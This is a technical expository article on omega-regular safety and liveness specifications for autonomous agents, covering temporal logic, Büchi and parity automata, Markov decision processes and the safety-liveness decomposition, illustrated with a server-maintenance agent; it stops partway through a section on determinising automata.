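# Omega-regular safety and liveness specifications for autonomous agents

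## Agents, infinite runs and specifications

An omega-regular specification is a rule, expressible by a machine with finitely many states, that sorts a system's infinite behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Such specifications come from automata theory and program verification, the study of how to prove that programs behave as intended. Researchers now also apply them to autonomous agents, such as robots, controllers and software that choose a sequence of actions in a partly random environment. In *Revelations*, a paper on agents with incomplete information, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) informally describe these specifications as requiring later good events to trump every bad event.

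### Why infinite runs

Early work on verification dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, and that are correct if they stop with the right output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this leaves out operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation" and which have no final output to check. He proposed judging them by how events depend on one another in time, for instance by whether the system eventually grants every request. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call such programs reactive systems, whose main role is to maintain an interaction with their environment.

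An agent with no fixed stopping time is a reactive system in this sense. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts episodic tasks, which reset after a finite sequence of steps, with continuing tasks such as autonomous monitoring or industrial process control, where the agent has a single uninterrupted lifetime. If a continuing task were judged only up to some large number of steps, the verdict would depend on where the cutoff fell. An outage at the last step would count as a failure even if service was about to return, and the agent would have no reason to prevent damage that appears just after the cutoff. No real machine runs forever, but the infinite run is a useful idealisation because the agent's obligations never lapse in it.

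The running example here is an agent that maintains a server. At each step exactly one of five events occurs: normal operation, outage, service restored, data corrupted, or data recovered from backup (for short: normal, outage, restored, corrupted, recovered). A run is the infinite sequence of events that the agent and its environment produce together, for instance

normal, normal, outage, outage, restored, normal, normal, …

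If an agent stops, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) repeats its final state forever, so that infinite sequences also cover terminating systems.

A specification is the set of acceptable runs. Alpern and Schneider call such a set a "property", and a program satisfies it when every run the program can produce belongs to the set. A run either belongs to the set or does not, so all runs in it are equally acceptable. If the specification requires that service eventually return after every outage, a run with one short outage a year is no more acceptable than a run with an outage every hour, provided service always returns.

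A run meets several requirements at once if it belongs to the set for each of them. Manna and Pnueli like that each requirement can be added or dropped separately, but they warn that a list of requirements may be incomplete. In their example, processes must never be in a critical section at the same time. Unless the specification also requires that each process get its turn, a system in which no process ever enters is formally correct. Similarly, an agent that leaves the server switched off forever meets the requirement that data never be corrupted. Specifications therefore usually need both a safety part, which forbids something bad, and a liveness part, which requires something good to happen.

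### Linear temporal logic

The most common language for describing an infinite set of infinite sequences is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine basic statements about a single step, such as "outage", using the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and four temporal operators. Whether a formula holds depends on the run and on the step from which it is evaluated. The definitions below follow the lecture notes *Automata and Reactive Systems* (Thomas, 2003).

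| Operator | Holds at step i if | Example for the server |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at step i + 1 | X normal: the server operates normally at the next step |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to j − 1 | ¬normal U recovered: the data come back from backup, and normal operation does not resume before that |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some step j ≥ i | F recovered: sooner or later the data come back from backup |
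| G φ ("always") | φ holds at every step j ≥ i | G ¬corrupted: data corruption never occurs |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. "Until" requires the second condition to hold eventually. Some papers use a weaker version that also holds if the first condition continues forever, so it helps to check the definition before comparing formulas from different papers.

Most useful specifications nest the operators. Pnueli's criterion of responsiveness becomes G(outage → F restored), which means that whenever there is an outage, service is restored at some later step. GF normal means that normal operation occurs infinitely often. FG normal is stronger because it requires operation to be normal at every step from some point onwards. A server that alternates forever between normal operation and outages satisfies GF normal but violates FG normal.

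### Büchi automata and the omega-regular class

A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and transitions labeled with events. It reads a run one event at a time and follows a matching transition at each step. An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects its input after the last symbol, but an infinite run has no last symbol. Some states of a Büchi automaton are therefore marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often.

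An automaton for G(outage → F restored) needs only two states, "clear", which is initial and accepting, and "waiting". An outage takes the automaton to "waiting", a restoration takes it back to "clear", and every other event leaves it where it is. If some outage is never followed by a restoration, the automaton stays in "waiting" from then on and visits "clear" only finitely often, so it rejects. Otherwise, it visits "clear" infinitely often, either by remaining there or by repeatedly returning, so it accepts.

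A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions for the same event, and it accepts a run if at least one series of choices leads through accepting states infinitely often. Such an automaton can recognize FG normal by moving, at any step, into an accepting state that has transitions for normal operation only. Thomas proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize this formula. If one existed, enough normal operation would bring it to an accepting state, since a run of only normal operation satisfies the formula. After an outage, enough normal operation would bring it to an accepting state again. Repeating this produces a run with infinitely many outages that still passes through accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton would wrongly accept it. The parity condition, a richer acceptance rule that gives each state a number, makes nondeterminism unnecessary.

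A set of runs is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton, deterministic or not, accepts exactly the runs in the set. Thomas also gives an equivalent definition without automata, in which an omega-regular set is a finite union of sets whose runs each consist of a finite beginning from one regular pattern followed by an endless series of pieces from another. Every non-empty omega-regular set therefore contains a run that ends in a repeating loop. For example, the set whose only member is the run with outages at steps 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and normal operation otherwise, is not omega-regular, because that run never settles into a loop.

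Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular set. Thomas's proof builds an automaton whose states record a truth value for each part of the formula, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the formula's length. However, some omega-regular sets cannot be defined in LTL. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, gave the now-standard example, the property that an event occurs at every second step and may or may not occur in between. Wolper wanted to express such properties because a program may have to check some condition every n steps. For example, a probe might check the server at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with a specification that requires normal operation at those steps and allows anything at the odd ones.

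It is tempting to write this as

normal ∧ G(normal → X ¬normal) ∧ G(¬normal → X normal),

but this formula forces the server out of normal operation at every odd step, and so excludes the run in which operation is always normal. No cleverer formula exists. Wolper considers runs in which the event is absent at a single step i and present everywhere else. A formula containing n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs with i greater than n. The probe's requirement, however, holds when i is odd and fails when i is even. An automaton with two states that take turns handles it easily. It is the freedom at the odd steps that defeats LTL, since LTL can express that an event occurs at every third step and at no other.

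### Chance and policies

Most of the literature adds probability by modelling the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. At each step the agent sees the state and picks an action, and the next state is drawn at random according to these probabilities. In many models the states carry labels, and the specification applies to the sequence of labels. In the server model each state has its own event, so the state and label sequences coincide.

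Suppose that when the server is operating normally, the next step is an outage with probability 1/100 and normal operation otherwise. During an outage, the agent can choose a plain restart or a forced restart. A plain restart restores service with probability 1/2; otherwise the outage continues. A forced restart always ends the outage, but it restores service with probability 9/10 and corrupts the data with probability 1/10. Once the data are corrupted, each attempt to load the backup succeeds with probability 4/5. The server returns to normal operation after service is restored or the data are recovered.

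A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it is a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over actions, so it may use memory and randomise. The policy "always try a plain restart" is memoryless because it depends only on the current state, while "try three plain restarts, then force one" needs memory to count the restarts already tried.

Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and every set of runs that an automaton can define has a probability. Belly and colleagues set out the usual construction, which first assigns probabilities to finite beginnings of runs. The probability of a beginning is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that this action leads to the next state. Starting in an outage, a policy that always uses plain restarts has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of failing once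 and then succeeding. If the policy picks a plain restart with probability 2/3 at each step, the same beginning, with plain restarts at both steps, has probability (2/3 × 1/2)² = 1/9. A standard theorem extends these probabilities, in exactly one way, to sets of infinite runs.

### Four questions for a checker

There are four things one may want to know about an MDP and a specification.

- Sure: is there a policy under which every possible run satisfies the specification?
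- Almost sure: is there a policy that satisfies it with probability 1?
- Limit sure: is there, for every ε > 0, a policy that satisfies it with probability at least 1 − ε?
- Value: what is the highest probability that policies can attain or approach?

Limit-sure satisfaction means having a value of 1, as *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) explains. Sure and almost-sure satisfaction are easy to confuse, but a coin example shows the difference. If a fair coin is tossed until it shows heads, the probability that the first n tosses are all tails is (1/2)ⁿ. This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so heads eventually appears with probability 1. But an infinite run of tails is still possible, because no single toss rules it out. "Eventually heads" therefore holds almost surely but not surely. In *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov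 Decision Processes*, Gaba (2026) describes the sure question as one that ignores the probabilities and treats the environment as an adversary. An adversary who controlled the coin would show tails every time.

The plain restart is such a coin. Starting from an outage, consider the specification ¬corrupted U restored, meaning that service returns with no corruption before then. Repeating the plain restart satisfies it almost surely, but no policy satisfies it surely, because plain restarts may fail forever and a forced restart may corrupt the data. If the agent had only the forced restart, the value would drop to 9/10.

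The choice of guarantee depends on how far one trusts the model. A sure guarantee holds even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model lists every possible transition, but for many tasks it cannot be achieved. An almost-sure guarantee would still hold if each restart worked with probability 1/1000 instead of 1/2, although the outage would last far longer on average. It can fail, however, if the chance of success shrinks with each attempt. If the first restart worked with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on, the server would stay down forever with probability 1/2. A finite MDP excludes this pattern because each state and action has one fixed set of probabilities, but the probabilities for failing hardware may well change over time.

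For a single omega-regular specification in an MDP, the almost-sure and limit-sure questions have the same answer, a result from earlier work that Chatterjee and Piterman restate in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018). The answers can differ when the agent cannot observe the state directly, and *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) treats the two questions as separate problems. Chatterjee and Piterman show that the answers can also differ in ordinary MDPs when a second specification must hold surely.

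In the server example, suppose that an outage must end on every run and that the agent should also avoid corrupting data during it. The agent can try n plain restarts and then force one. The outage then ends on every run, and the probability of corruption is (1/2)ⁿ × 1/10, which can be made arbitrarily small by increasing n but is never zero. Any policy that ends the outage on every run must force a restart after some finite series of failed plain restarts, and that series has positive probability. The agent can therefore meet both demands in the limit-sure sense but not in the almost-sure sense.

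Chatterjee and Piterman also prove that combining a sure demand with an almost-sure one can require infinite memory. Suppose every outage must surely end, and corruption must almost surely occur only finitely often. An agent with bounded memory must force a restart after a bounded number of failures, so each outage carries at least some fixed chance of corruption. Over infinitely many outages, corruption then almost surely occurs infinitely often. An agent that allows k plain restarts in the k-th outage before forcing one meets both demands, because the chances of corruption over all outages add up to at most 1/10. This agent needs infinite memory because it must count the outages, and the count grows without limit.

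## Safety and liveness, defined exactly

A correctness proof for a program that is meant to stop must show that if the program stops, its output is right, and that it does stop. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, generalised these two requirements to programs with several concurrent processes. His safety properties state that "something will not happen" and his liveness properties that "something must happen". Later authors added adjectives to make the usual slogans that bad things do not happen and good things do. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls taking both names from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent systems. Neither term had a rigorous definition until Lamport (1984) formalised safety and Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalised liveness.

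### The two definitions

The formal definitions depend only on which finite beginnings of a run still have an acceptable continuation, and they don't use the words "good" or "bad". Let P be a specification, σ and β infinite runs, and α a finite sequence of events. Let σᵢ be the first i events of σ, and αβ be α followed by β. Alpern and Schneider define safety and liveness as follows.

- Safety: ∀σ ∉ P ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P. Every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation is acceptable.
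- Liveness: ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P. Every finite beginning has at least one acceptable continuation.

G ¬corrupted is a safety property, because a run that violates it has a first corrupted step, and no continuation from there can satisfy the property. F recovered is a liveness property, because any finite beginning can continue with "recovered, normal, normal, …". The set of all runs is the only property that is both. If a safety property excludes a run, some finite beginning of that run has no acceptable continuation, but a liveness property requires every finite beginning to have one.

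The definitions are asymmetric because a violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, whereas the "good thing" of a liveness property may be spread over the whole run. For GF normal, the good thing consists of infinitely many steps of normal operation, so no single step establishes that the property holds.

The continuation β ranges over all sequences of events, including those that the agent's world rules out. A fire that destroys the only backup can make F recovered unachievable at a definite moment, but F recovered is still a liveness property. Whether an agent can still satisfy a specification depends on the model of its world, which does not affect the classification.

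### Which bad things count

G(outage → F restored) is a pure liveness property, with no safety component, even though it mentions a bad event. Any finite prefix can be continued with "restored, normal, normal, …", which ensures that a restoration follows every outage, so no finite prefix permanently violates the requirement.

Now suppose that service must return within ten steps of every outage:

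G(outage → (X restored ∨ XX restored ∨ … ∨ X¹⁰ restored)),

where X¹⁰ stands for ten X operators in a row. A run that violates this has an outage at some step i and no restoration at any of the steps i + 1 to i + 10. Once step i + 10 has passed, no continuation helps, so this is a safety property. Its "bad thing" is ten steps without a repair. The outage itself is still forgivable.

The bad thing in a safety property is therefore one that no later event can remedy, which Alpern and Schneider call "irremediable." An outage or a corruption is a bad thing in this technical sense only if the specification leaves no way to make up for it. Specifications that let later events make up for bad ones need a different description, which uses priorities.

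*A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) takes further test cases from Martin Rem. Applied to the server, two of them are "corruption occurs only finitely often" and "corruption occurs infinitely often". Both are liveness properties, although each is the negation of the other, because any finite beginning can be continued to satisfy either one. The second shows that the "good thing" in a liveness property need not be desirable. Another of Rem's cases becomes "the first event is an outage, and some later event is not". This is neither safety nor liveness. It is not liveness because a run that starts with normal operation violates it immediately, whatever happens later. It is not safety because a run of endless outages violates it, even though every finite beginning of that run can still be continued to satisfy it.

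### Every specification is an intersection of the two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every specification P, omega-regular or not, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topology in which two runs are close when they share a long beginning. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets in this topology, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. The following argument uses Manna and Pnueli's construction, which needs only finite beginnings.

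Let cl(P), the closure of P, be the set of runs whose every finite prefix can be extended to a run in P. Let L(P) be the set of runs that are in P or outside cl(P).

1. cl(P) contains P, because a run in P is itself a continuation of each of its beginnings.
2. cl(P) is a safety property. If σ is outside cl(P), some beginning σᵢ has no continuation in P. Every run that starts with σᵢ has this same beginning and is therefore outside cl(P) too.
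3. L(P) is a liveness property. Take any finite α. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting run is in L(P). If it has none, every run that starts with α is outside cl(P), and so in L(P).
4. The intersection of cl(P) and L(P) is P. A run in L(P) is in P or outside cl(P), so if it is also in cl(P), it must be in P. Conversely, every run in P is in both sets.

As an example, give the server a sixth possible event, "backup", in which it copies its data. The specification "no corruption before the first backup, and a backup eventually" is

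P = ¬corrupted U backup.

A finite beginning has a continuation in P exactly when no corruption in it precedes the first backup. The closure therefore contains the runs in P and also the runs with neither a backup nor a corruption, which never reach the required backup but never lose the chance of one either:

cl(P) = (¬corrupted U backup) ∨ G ¬corrupted.

The runs outside the closure are those in which corruption comes before any backup. Adding them to P gives

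L(P) = F(backup ∨ corrupted).

The liveness part accepts a run if its data were corrupted, which is harmless because the safety part already excludes that run. L(P) is the weakest requirement that yields P together with cl(P). The split is not unique, since the more natural F backup also works, and Manna and Pnueli choose it for formulas of this shape.

Liveness properties can also be incompatible with each other. For example, no run satisfies both FG normal and FG outage. Gordon Plotkin, whose topological description of safety and liveness underlies the original proof, was unhappy with the definition for this reason. Alpern and Schneider show that every specification P is an intersection of two liveness properties. For the server, these can be "P or FG normal" and "P or FG outage". Each is a liveness property because any beginning can continue with endless normal operation or endless outages,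 respectively, and a run that satisfies both must be in P. Someone who lists several liveness requirements for an agent therefore still has to check that they are compatible.

They also considered narrower definitions. One, which they call absolute liveness, requires an acceptable run to remain acceptable when any finite sequence is added before it. G(outage → F restored) does not meet this requirement. A run of uninterrupted normal operation satisfies the formula, but adding an outage at the start violates it because "restored" never occurs. The formula expresses guaranteed service, a standard example of liveness, so they kept the wider definition.

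### Reading the split off an automaton

*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to obtain a property's safety and liveness parts from a deterministic Büchi automaton. The automaton may lack a transition for some event in some state, and it rejects any run that requires a missing transition. An automaton for ¬corrupted U backup needs only two states, "waiting" and "done". The initial state, "waiting", is not accepting. From there, a backup leads to "done", a corruption has no transition, and every other event keeps the automaton in "waiting". The "done" state is accepting and loops on every event.

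To get the safety part, one deletes every state from which the automaton cannot reach an accepting state that it can keep revisiting, since it can accept nothing from there, and then makes all remaining states accepting. In the example, no states are deleted and "waiting" becomes accepting. The new automaton rejects a run only if corruption comes before any backup, so it recognises cl(P).

The liveness part is built by making the same deletions in the original automaton, leaving its accepting states unchanged, and adding an accepting state that loops on every event. Every missing transition is then directed to this new state. In the example, a corruption in "waiting" now leads there. The automaton accepts exactly the runs that contain a backup or a corruption, which are again the runs that satisfy F(backup ∨ corrupted).

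Safety and liveness also call for different proofs because their automata reject in different ways. The safety automaton can reject only at a missing transition, so a proof needs only an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the server starts in normal operation and the agent always uses plain restarts. Then "normal", "outage" and "restored" are each always followed by one of the same three events, which proves G ¬corrupted. The liveness automaton has no missing transitions and can reject only by cycling forever among non-accepting states. A proof that this never happens needs a quantity that decreases at each step among those states but cannot decrease forever. If the agent tries three plain restarts and then forces one, the number of attempts left drops at every step of an outage, so every outage ends. No such quantity exists for an agent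 that tries only plain restarts, because its outages end almost surely but an endless outage is possible.

The construction of the liveness part fails for nondeterministic automata, such as the one for FG normal, which has to guess when the last outage is over. If every missing transition led to a state that accepts everything, the automaton could guess too early, meet another outage and accept, even on a run with infinitely many outages. Alpern and Schneider defended their restriction to deterministic automata with a result about finite-state programs. If such a program satisfies a specification given by a nondeterministic automaton, it also satisfies a stricter one given by a deterministic automaton. This may be enough for verifying a finished program, but it does not show how to split the original specification.

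The 1985 theorem does not fill this gap by itself, because it splits an omega-regular set into two sets of runs without guaranteeing that finite automata can recognise them. The topological argument uses the smallest safety property that contains P. This property is an intersection of possibly infinitely many sets, and infinite intersections or unions of omega-regular sets may not be omega-regular. For instance, "the first outage occurs at step n" is omega-regular for each fixed n, but the union of these sets over all powers of 10 is not. Manolios and Trefler point out that an earlier algebraic generalisation by Gumm does not help, since it also requires infinite unions to stay within the class.

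Their own theorem needs only finite unions and intersections, complements, and a closure operation with three properties: the closure of a set contains the set, closing a second time adds nothing, and a larger set has a closure at least as large. The omega-regular sets meet these conditions. Their finite unions, intersections and complements are omega-regular, and the recipe for the safety part, deleting dead states and making the rest accepting, yields an automaton for cl(P) even if the original is nondeterministic. For the liveness part, one complements the automaton for cl(P) and builds an automaton that accepts whatever the complement or the original accepts. Every omega-regular specification therefore splits into an omega-regular safety property and an omega-regular liveness property.

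### Six classes

"Liveness" covers demands ranging from a single recovery to permanent stability. Manna and Pnueli proposed a finer classification, based on a test that each finite beginning of a run either passes or fails, such as "contains no corruption". Four basic classes differ in how many beginnings of the run must pass, and combining these classes with "and", "or" and "not" gives two more.

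| Class | Which beginnings must pass | Server example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | G ¬corrupted: the data are never corrupted |
| Guarantee | at least one | F recovered: a recovery happens at least once |
| Obligation | combinations of safety and guarantee | G ¬corrupted ∨ F recovered: there is no corruption at all, or there is at least one recovery |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | G(corrupted → F recovered): a recovery follows every corruption |
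| Persistence | all but finitely many | FG ¬corrupted: corruption stops for good at some point |
| Reactivity | combinations of recurrence and persistence | GF corrupted → GF recovered: if corruption keeps happening, so does recovery |

Every safety property is also a recurrence property. For example, the data are never corrupted exactly when infinitely many beginnings of the run are free of corruption. Obligation contains both safety and guarantee, and is exactly the overlap of recurrence and persistence. Reactivity contains all the other classes and every specification that LTL can express. Negation turns safety into guarantee and recurrence into persistence, and vice versa.

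Properties in the same class can differ in whether they are liveness properties. F recovered and ¬corrupted U backup are both guarantee properties, since a finite beginning is enough to guarantee each, but only F recovered is a liveness property. Manna and Pnueli show that every specification in a class other than safety is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, with the liveness property belonging to the same class as the specification.

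The formula G(bad → F good), known as the response pattern, is a recurrence property, although it seems to impose a separate requirement for each bad event. A beginning passes the relevant test if it leaves no bad event unanswered. If a good event follows every bad one, infinitely many beginnings pass, because the next good event answers all the bad events still waiting. If some bad event is never answered, every beginning that includes it fails, so only finitely many can pass. The two-state automaton for G(outage → F restored) applies this test when it returns to "clear". More generally, a characterisation in Thomas implies that the omega-regular recurrence properties are those that deterministic Büchi automata recognise. The persistence property FG normal has no such automaton, so it is not a recurrence property.

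Names vary between texts. *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* (Manna, 2009) calls the whole recurrence class "response". The class matters in practice. Spot, a software tool for LTL and automata, can report the lowest class of any formula. Of 55 common LTL patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998, it puts 37 in safety, 12 in recurrence, and 6 in the other four classes combined.

The reactivity example is weaker than the response pattern because it allows any finite number of corruptions to go without a recovery. An agent can hardly exploit this, since it never learns whether more corruptions will follow. Manna and Pnueli conclude that any reasonable implementation must try to respond every time, and that the weaker formula merely allows finitely many failures.

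## When a later good event trumps a bad one

The response pattern G(bad → F good) treats all bad events alike, but some are more serious than others. Restoring a server's service, for instance, does nothing for corrupted data. Priorities, which are whole numbers attached to events or states, express such differences. An odd priority marks a bad event, an even one marks a good or neutral event, and larger priorities outrank smaller ones. The server's five events get these priorities:

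| Event | normal | outage | restored | corrupted | recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An event with a larger even priority trumps any bad event that occurred earlier in the run. Both a restoration and a recovery trump an earlier outage, but only a recovery trumps an earlier corruption.

The parity condition requires that the largest priority occurring infinitely often be even. At least one priority must occur infinitely often, because a run has infinitely many steps but only finitely many priorities. *Optimal Transformations of Muller Conditions* (2020) credits the condition to Mostowski. The table applies it to runs that repeat a few events forever.

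| Events that repeat forever | Largest priority | Parity condition |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 0 | satisfied |
| normal, outage | 1 | violated |
| outage, restored | 2 | satisfied |
| outage, restored, corrupted | 3 | violated |
| outage, corrupted, recovered | 4 | satisfied |

In many papers, the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often must be even, rather than the largest. Casares, Colcombet and colleagues (2023) use this convention in *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata*, and so does *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025). Thomas uses the largest, as here, and so do Belly and colleagues. Mixing up the two conventions can reverse a verdict. For example, a run that alternates between priorities 1 and 2 satisfies the condition if the largest must be even, but violates it if the smallest must be. Subtracting every priority from an even number at least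 as large as all of them converts between the conventions, because it reverses the order and keeps odd numbers odd. Subtracting from 4 gives recovered 0, corrupted 1, restored 2, outage 3 and normal 4.

### What the condition requires exactly

In the caption of a figure about simulated agents, Belly and colleagues explain omega-regular specifications in terms of bad events that "must all be trumped" by future good ones. As a description of the parity condition, this is slightly too strong. Consider the run

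corrupted, restored, restored, restored, …

with priorities 3, 2, 2, 2, and so on. Only priority 2 occurs infinitely often, so the run satisfies the parity condition, although no recovery ever trumps the corruption.

A run satisfies the parity condition if and only if all but finitely many of its bad events are trumped. *Parity and Streett Games with Costs* (Fijalkow and Zimmermann, 2012) states the condition this way, calling an odd priority a request and a larger even one its answer. *Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2013) says that every odd priority must be followed by a better even one "in the limit", which also allows finitely many exceptions.

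To prove the equivalence, let m be the largest priority that occurs infinitely often. Only finitely many priorities are larger than m, and each occurs finitely often, so no priority exceeds m from some step N onwards.

- Suppose m is even. A bad event at step N or later has an odd priority of at most m, which must be smaller than m. Since m occurs again after that event, it trumps it. Only bad events before step N can stay untrumped, and there are finitely many of those.
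- Suppose m is odd. From step N onwards there are infinitely many events with priority m. They are all bad, and no larger priority follows any of them, so infinitely many bad events stay untrumped.

The proof requires finitely many priorities. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, …, the next number trumps each odd one, but no priority occurs infinitely often, so there would be nothing to compare under the parity condition.

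### The strict rule

One can also take the caption literally and require that every bad event be trumped, without exceptions. For the server this strict rule is the formula

G(outage → F(restored ∨ recovered)) ∧ G(corrupted → F recovered).

*Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) gives a general LTL formula for the parity condition, which for the server becomes

(GF outage → GF(restored ∨ recovered)) ∧ (GF corrupted → GF recovered).

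The two formulas pair the same bad and good events. The strict rule requires a good event after each bad one, while the parity condition requires infinitely many good events only if there are infinitely many bad ones.

The strict rule is a conjunction of response properties, one for each odd priority. A deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it by storing the most serious bad event that has not yet been answered. Fijalkow and Zimmermann use this construction for games. For the server, the automaton needs three states. The state "clear" is the initial state and the only accepting one.

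| State | normal | outage | restored | corrupted | recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | outage pending | clear | corruption pending | clear |
| outage pending | outage pending | outage pending | clear | corruption pending | clear |
| corruption pending | corruption pending | corruption pending | corruption pending | corruption pending | clear |

The automaton only needs to store the most serious pending bad event, because anything that trumps it also trumps all lesser ones. Whenever the automaton is in "clear", all bad events so far have been trumped, so a run that returns there infinitely often obeys the strict rule. Conversely, suppose a run obeys the strict rule. While the automaton is away from "clear", the pending priority can only rise, and only finitely many times. Once it stops rising, the event that trumps it takes the automaton back to "clear".

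How much the strict rule and the parity condition differ depends on which priorities are available. If the only events are normal operation, with priority 0, and outages, with priority 1, nothing can trump an outage because no even priority exceeds 1. The strict rule then becomes the pure safety property G ¬outage, while the parity condition becomes FG ¬outage, which allows finitely many outages. If the only priorities are 1 and 2, the two conditions are equivalent. Both hold exactly when priority 2 occurs infinitely often, because otherwise the run eventually contains only 1s, which nothing trumps. Belly and colleagues call a parity condition with priorities 1 and 2 a Büchi objective and one with priorities 0 and 1 a co-Büchi objective.

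The strict rule is too weak to serve as a general specification language, though it may look more sensible than the parity condition. A deterministic Büchi automaton can always check the strict rule, and no such automaton exists for FG normal, so the rule cannot express FG normal. Attaching the priorities to the states of another deterministic automaton does not help, because that automaton and the memory of pending events combine into a single deterministic Büchi automaton. The parity condition can express every omega-regular specification, but only because it allows finitely many exceptions.

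### The objection about catastrophes

If the data are corrupted a thousand times without recovery, and the server then operates normally forever, the run still satisfies the parity condition. The condition therefore gives an agent that can prevent all further corruption no reason to repair the damage already done. This is careless for a server, but it would be unacceptable for an agent that could injure someone, because the specification would permit any finite number of injuries.

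No other standard acceptance condition solves the problem. The parity condition is prefix-independent, so adding or removing a finite prefix never changes the verdict. Casares and colleagues point out that the same is true of the Büchi, co-Büchi, Rabin, Streett and Muller conditions, all of which depend only on what occurs infinitely often.

The solution is to attach the priorities to the states of an automaton that tracks what has happened. An event that nothing can make up for leads to an absorbing state, which has an odd priority and which the automaton never leaves. If data corruption is such an event, the automaton needs two states, "intact" with priority 0 and "lost" with priority 1. Corruption takes it from "intact" to "lost", where it stays. After a single corruption, every priority is 1, so no larger even priority can follow. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the runs that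 satisfy G ¬corrupted. Thomas uses an absorbing state in the same way to turn an automaton for a safety property into a Büchi automaton.

The same method can set any limit on the number of catastrophes. To allow at most three corruptions, the automaton counts them and enters "lost" at the fourth. The method can also combine safety with trumping. Suppose a fire could destroy the server's only backup. The automaton can have one state for each of the five ordinary events, with that event's priority, and an absorbing state that it enters if there is a fire. Unless a fire occurs, recoveries trump corruptions as before.

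Sometimes no extra automaton is needed because the model of the agent's world already records whether the data are still corrupted. The event "corrupted" could mean that, at this step, the data become corrupted or that they are in a corrupted state. Under the second reading, a server that never recovers its data has priority 3 at every later step and so violates the parity condition.

Omega-regular specifications include every omega-regular safety property, so the objection is not an argument against them as such. It does show that the designer has to decide in advance which events are irreparable. If the designer gives such an event an ordinary odd priority and forgets the absorbing state, a run can still satisfy the parity condition after any finite number of occurrences.

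### Rank and number

Absorbing states do not change the fact that trumping depends on rank and ignores numbers. One recovery trumps a million earlier outages and corruptions, while a million restorations do not trump a single corruption. A run of uninterrupted normal operation satisfies the parity condition, and so does

corrupted, recovered, corrupted, recovered, …

An agent that never breaks the server and one that breaks and repairs it forever thus count as equally good. Yet a run in which bad steps are much rarer can fail. Suppose the data are corrupted at steps 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and operation is normal at all other steps. The share of bad steps tends to zero, but the run violates the condition because 3 is the largest priority that occurs infinitely often.

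This makes priorities a poor way to express trade-offs. They suit cases where a repair fully restores what was lost. If the number of bad events or the time until each repair matters, the specification needs an additional constraint, such as a bound on the delay.

### Deterministic parity automata

The kind of automaton used for irreparable events is called a deterministic parity automaton. It has finitely many states, one of them initial, exactly one transition for each state and event, and a priority for each state. It accepts a run if the priorities of the run's states satisfy the parity condition.

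Even the simple response pattern G(bad → F good) needs such an automaton. One might try to attach priorities directly to the events, with 1 for bad, 2 for good and 0 for everything else. But the run in which one bad event occurs and nothing of note ever follows would then have the priorities 1, 0, 0, 0, … and satisfy the parity condition, although it violates the formula. These priorities express only GF bad → GF good. To recognise the response pattern itself, it is enough to give priorities to the states of the two-state Büchi automaton for G(outage → F restored):

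| State | Priority | After a bad event | After a good event | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 2 | waiting | clear | clear |
| waiting | 1 | waiting | clear | waiting |

The state "waiting" works like the absorbing state "lost", except that a good event leads out of it. The priority of "clear" must be 2 rather than 0, because a run with infinitely many bad events, each followed by a good one, visits both "waiting" and "clear" infinitely often, and "clear" must then outrank "waiting".

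No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize FG normal, but a deterministic parity automaton for it also needs only two states. The automaton enters a state with priority 0 after each normal event and a state with priority 1 after any other event. It accepts exactly when it enters the priority-1 state only finitely often.

### Why the pattern covers every omega-regular specification

The Büchi automaton for an omega-regular specification may be nondeterministic, and turning it into a deterministic parity automaton takes two steps.

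The first step removes the nondeterminism. For automata on finite inputs, it is enough to track the set of states the automaton could be in. Thomas shows that this does not work for infinite runs, and the nondeterministic automaton for FG normal illustrates why. On a run with infinitely many outages separated by normal operation, this set contains the accepting state infinitely often, but only because the automaton guesses after each outage that it was the last, and the next outage proves each guess wrong.

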